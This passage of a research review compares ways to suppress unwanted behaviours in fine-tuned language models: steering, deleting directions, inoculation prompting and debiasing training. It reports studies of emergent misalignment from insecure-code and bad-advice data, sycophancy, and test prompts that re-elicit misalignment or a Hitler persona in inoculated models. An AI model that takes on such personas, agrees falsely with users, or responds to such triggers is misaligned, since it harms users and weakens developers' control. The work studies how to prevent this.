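Preventative steering against hallucination had a large side effect on safety, mostly at strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. The hallucination data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance stayed at 48% for HarmBench requests but rose from 42% to 59% for the unsafe requests in XSTest. All these figures come from single runs.

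### Deleting one direction at either stage

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison between deleting a direction during fine-tuning and deleting the same direction from the fine-tuned model at inference.

They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They treat this as a spurious correlation. The people who collected the code chose examples that look as if someone hid the flaws on purpose, so every example combines a task (writing insecure code) with a malicious persona, and the model learns both. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when it was presented as teaching material, which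 supports this explanation.

To find the persona's direction without labels, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and split each weight update by singular value decomposition. They take the strongest component to be the persona. If *a* is the strength of the persona's signal, *m* that of the task's, and the task is spread over *r* directions, they prove that the overlap between this component and the true persona is at least

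1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*),

minus an error that shrinks as the data set grows. For a persona five times as strong as a task spread over 25 directions, the bound is 0.92. The proof assumes that the persona is the same in every example and that the task is varied. Sun and Troitskii made the opposite assumption when they discarded the weakest components as likely shortcuts. Both may be right for their own data, since a shortcut such as negation appears in only some examples.

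The team's own method, GRASP, then repeats the fine-tuning from the original weights. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient *g* that would strengthen the persona:

*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ,

where *u* and *v* are the output and input directions of the strongest component. The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning can't make it rely on them more.

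The comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in two tests. In the first, the model was trained on 7,049 chats containing subtly bad medical advice. In the second, it was trained on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, how closely medical answers followed the style of the training data, the probability of a right-leaning answer on political topics unrelated to finance, and the quality of financial advice.

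| Method | Misaligned answers | Medical style (0–5) | Right-leaning answers | Financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | not given | not given | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Direction deleted during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Direction deleted at inference | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

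In both tests, deleting the direction at inference removed more of the unwanted behaviour than deleting it during fine-tuning. Deletion at inference undid about 42% of the political drift, compared with 10% for deletion during fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a network trained with one direction blocked can learn the persona along others, whereas a network trained without the block has already learned it along the direction that is later deleted. Something similar happened in a test with insecure code that used labelled answers to find the direction and kept the gradients from strengthening it. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two.

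In the medical test, deletion at inference also had worse side effects than deletion during fine-tuning. The model refused 65 of the 800 general questions and engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. The refusals are the clearer drawback. Most developers would not mind a low "medical style" score, because the fine-tuning task was to give bad medical advice, and such advice raises the score. In the political test, the side effects were almost the same at both stages.

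GRASP has the best overall balance, but the evidence for this is limited, since a rate of 0.5% is only four answers in 800 and 0.3% is about two. In the financial test, every fine-tuned model gave worse advice than the original, so a developer would have done better not to fine-tune on these data.

The idea of deleting directions during fine-tuning comes from concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT deletes directions that people have identified as unwanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite its published results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 4.0% misaligned answers, and the two versions of CAFT gave 0.5% and 2.4%. The model was meant to learn to write insecure code, and the share of held-out tasks on which it did so fell from 93.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.8% and 87.3%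 with CAFT. GRASP gave 0.0% misaligned answers and 92.3% insecure code. These figures exclude incoherent answers, and without that exclusion the rate for ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%. The comparison does not include deletion at inference alone.

### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind preventative steering without access to the model's activations. The developer tells the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves out that instruction when the model is in use.

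In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the weights to change.

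Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a spurious correlation in the strict sense. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this link. The inoculation prompts described the shortcut, for instance that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment.

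The best of six inoculation prompts used in training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and even the worst did much better than an instruction given only at test time. That instruction told the model that any review could have any rating regardless of category. It made little difference by itself but slightly improved most of the inoculated models. The results are averages over at least ten training runs.

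Both stages used the same base model and training data, but the inoculation prompts named ambiance, whereas the test-time instruction only mentioned categories. Wichers and colleagues did not try activation steering at inference, so the result is not evidence against it. Inoculation prompts about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the developer needs to know what the shortcut is.

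The training data contained no reviews that broke the pattern, so group DRO and reweighting would have had no such examples to give more weight and couldn't have helped. Inoculation relies instead on the model's existing ability to interpret a description of the shortcut. Prompts that made the original model use the shortcut more strongly tended to work better in training, with a correlation of 0.90.

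Sycophancy can also be a shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on maths problems in which the user always proposed the correct solution, so agreeing with the user was always right. At test time, the user was sometimes wrong. Most inoculation prompts stating that the user was correct reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The best of seven test-time instructions reduced false agreement only slightly. Small differences in the wording of inoculation prompts mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

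### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour in other contexts. When Wichers and colleagues told their inoculated model at test time to use the ambiance shortcut, it used the shortcut more than a model trained without inoculation did. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models.

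*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured this in models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, 11% of their answers were misaligned. One inoculation prompt lowered this to 2%, but some test prompts raised it to 13%. When the test prompt was the inoculation prompt, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt restores more of the behaviour when it produces activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

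Preventative steering could have the same weakness, because a prompt that moves the activations along the added vector would recreate the training conditions. Tang and colleagues' safety tests don't establish whether it does. Mendelson and Belinkov's probing results raise a similar concern about debiased natural language inference models.

### Stereotypes and whole-response correction

Only some of these behaviours are strictly spurious correlations. The ambiance reviews and the maths problems contain one, and the Reddit data come close because they link a topic to a political slant. Tang and colleagues' sycophancy data contain no such correlation, because the trait is part of the reply and there is no label for it to predict. Their results show how well each stage suppresses a behaviour, but not whether a model would predict correctly if a correlation reversed.

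Stereotypes fall in between. BBQ, a standard benchmark, asks questions about people from different social groups, and the text often doesn't contain the answer. A model that picks the man as the likelier engineer is using gender, a feature of the input, to predict the answer. But the link between gender and job comes from a huge body of pretraining text, so nobody knows how strong it is or can build a test set that exactly reverses it. Wrong answers may also have other causes. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found stereotyped reasoning in only 29.2% of the 89 errors that Qwen3-8B made on 1,000 BBQ questions.

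In one study, models that write out their reasoning before answering often justified a stereotype when their reasoning was forced to begin with one. Between 11.8% and 32.6% of the responses included a word such as "wait" or "but", yet most of those responses still reached a biased conclusion.

Asking a model to review and revise its whole response lowered its average score across six fairness and two general benchmarks. The drop ranged from 6.5 to 13.5 points across the four models tested. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 33.5% to 57.8% on UnQover, another test of stereotypes, but declined on the other seven benchmarks.

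Self-Debias instead trains the model to correct individual steps. It takes a biased and an unbiased line of reasoning with the same beginning, and raises the probability of the unbiased continuation relative to the biased one. The training does not target the shared beginning, which may be sound. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.5 to 81.7. Over two-thirds of the gain came from two benchmarks, one on credit decisions and one on general science questions. BBQ supplied part of the training data.

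Adding an inference-time correction to the trained model brought little or no benefit. The model's own learned self-correction raised the average by 0.4 points, while six other methods lowered it by 0.2 to 3.1 points. BiasFilter, which filters the model's output, lowered it the most. These comparisons used prompts and filters, so they don't show that steering activations would also fail.

### Steering against preference training

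Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, do compare activation steering with training. Like Self-Debias, C2PO learns from pairs of sound and biased reasoning. If Δ is the difference between their length-adjusted log-probabilities, the loss is

*L* = −*λ* log σ(Δ) + (1 − *λ*) max(0, *δ* − Δ)².

The first term is the usual preference loss, which has little effect once the model clearly prefers the sound reasoning. The second term keeps increasing the difference until it reaches a margin *δ*.

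The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. CAL changes the prompt and FairSteer steers activations, both at inference. The other methods train the model. The bias scores measure how much error rates differ between social groups, so lower is better.

| Method | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias | UnQover accuracy | UnQover bias | HANS | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.4% | 4.8 | 13.2% | 15.7 | 57.1% | 60.1% |
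| CAL | 45.6% | 3.8 | 23.6% | 10.0 | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| FairSteer | 48.7% | 3.5 | 26.4% | 9.8 | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| BiasDPO | 57.6% | 9.1 | 18.4% | 20.2 | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| BiasDPO with C2PO | 65.5% | 6.5 | 35.4% | 19.2 | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| Fairness regularisation | 88.6% | 7.9 | 91.9% | 10.5 | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| Fairness regularisation with C2PO | 89.1% | 8.0 | 93.1% | 9.2 | 93.7% | 47.6% |

Training raised accuracy much more than the two inference methods did, but only the inference methods lowered the bias score on BBQ. They also lowered accuracy on BBQ, and a model can get a low bias score by being wrong equally often about every group.

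Another reason for caution about the accuracy gains is that C2PO's training examples come from BBQ, UnQover, MNLI and HANS, so HANS no longer works as a shifted test set here, even though the training and test examples are different. On StereoSet, which was not used for training, every trained model in the comparison did worse than the uncorrected one. On WinoBias, also unseen in training, all methods stayed close to 50%. The BBQ figures for fairness regularisation are also identical for this model and one twice its size, which may be a copying error.

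FairSteer did much better in its own paper, *FairSteer* (2025), which reports higher BBQ accuracy on all six models tested without examples in the prompt. On Llama3-8B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 90.2%, and the bias score for ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 1.5. Much of this depended on a detector that applies the steering vector only when the activations look biased. Without it, accuracy fell to 62.2%. These results may differ from the table above because the papers tested different models, but each paper's results also favour its own method.

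Indiscriminate steering can damage a model's other abilities because the same parts of the network serve several purposes. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (*Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, 2025) looked for the connections that carry stereotypes about nationality and gender in GPT-2 and Llama-2. At inference, they replaced the signals on those connections with signals from a neutral input, such as "Abc people are so" in place of "Afghan people are so". This reduced biased completions but also affected unrelated tasks, including recognising names and judging grammar. The important connections changed when the model was fine-tuned, even on data unrelated to the bias, so a developer who corrects a model this way would have to locate them again after each round of fine-tuning.
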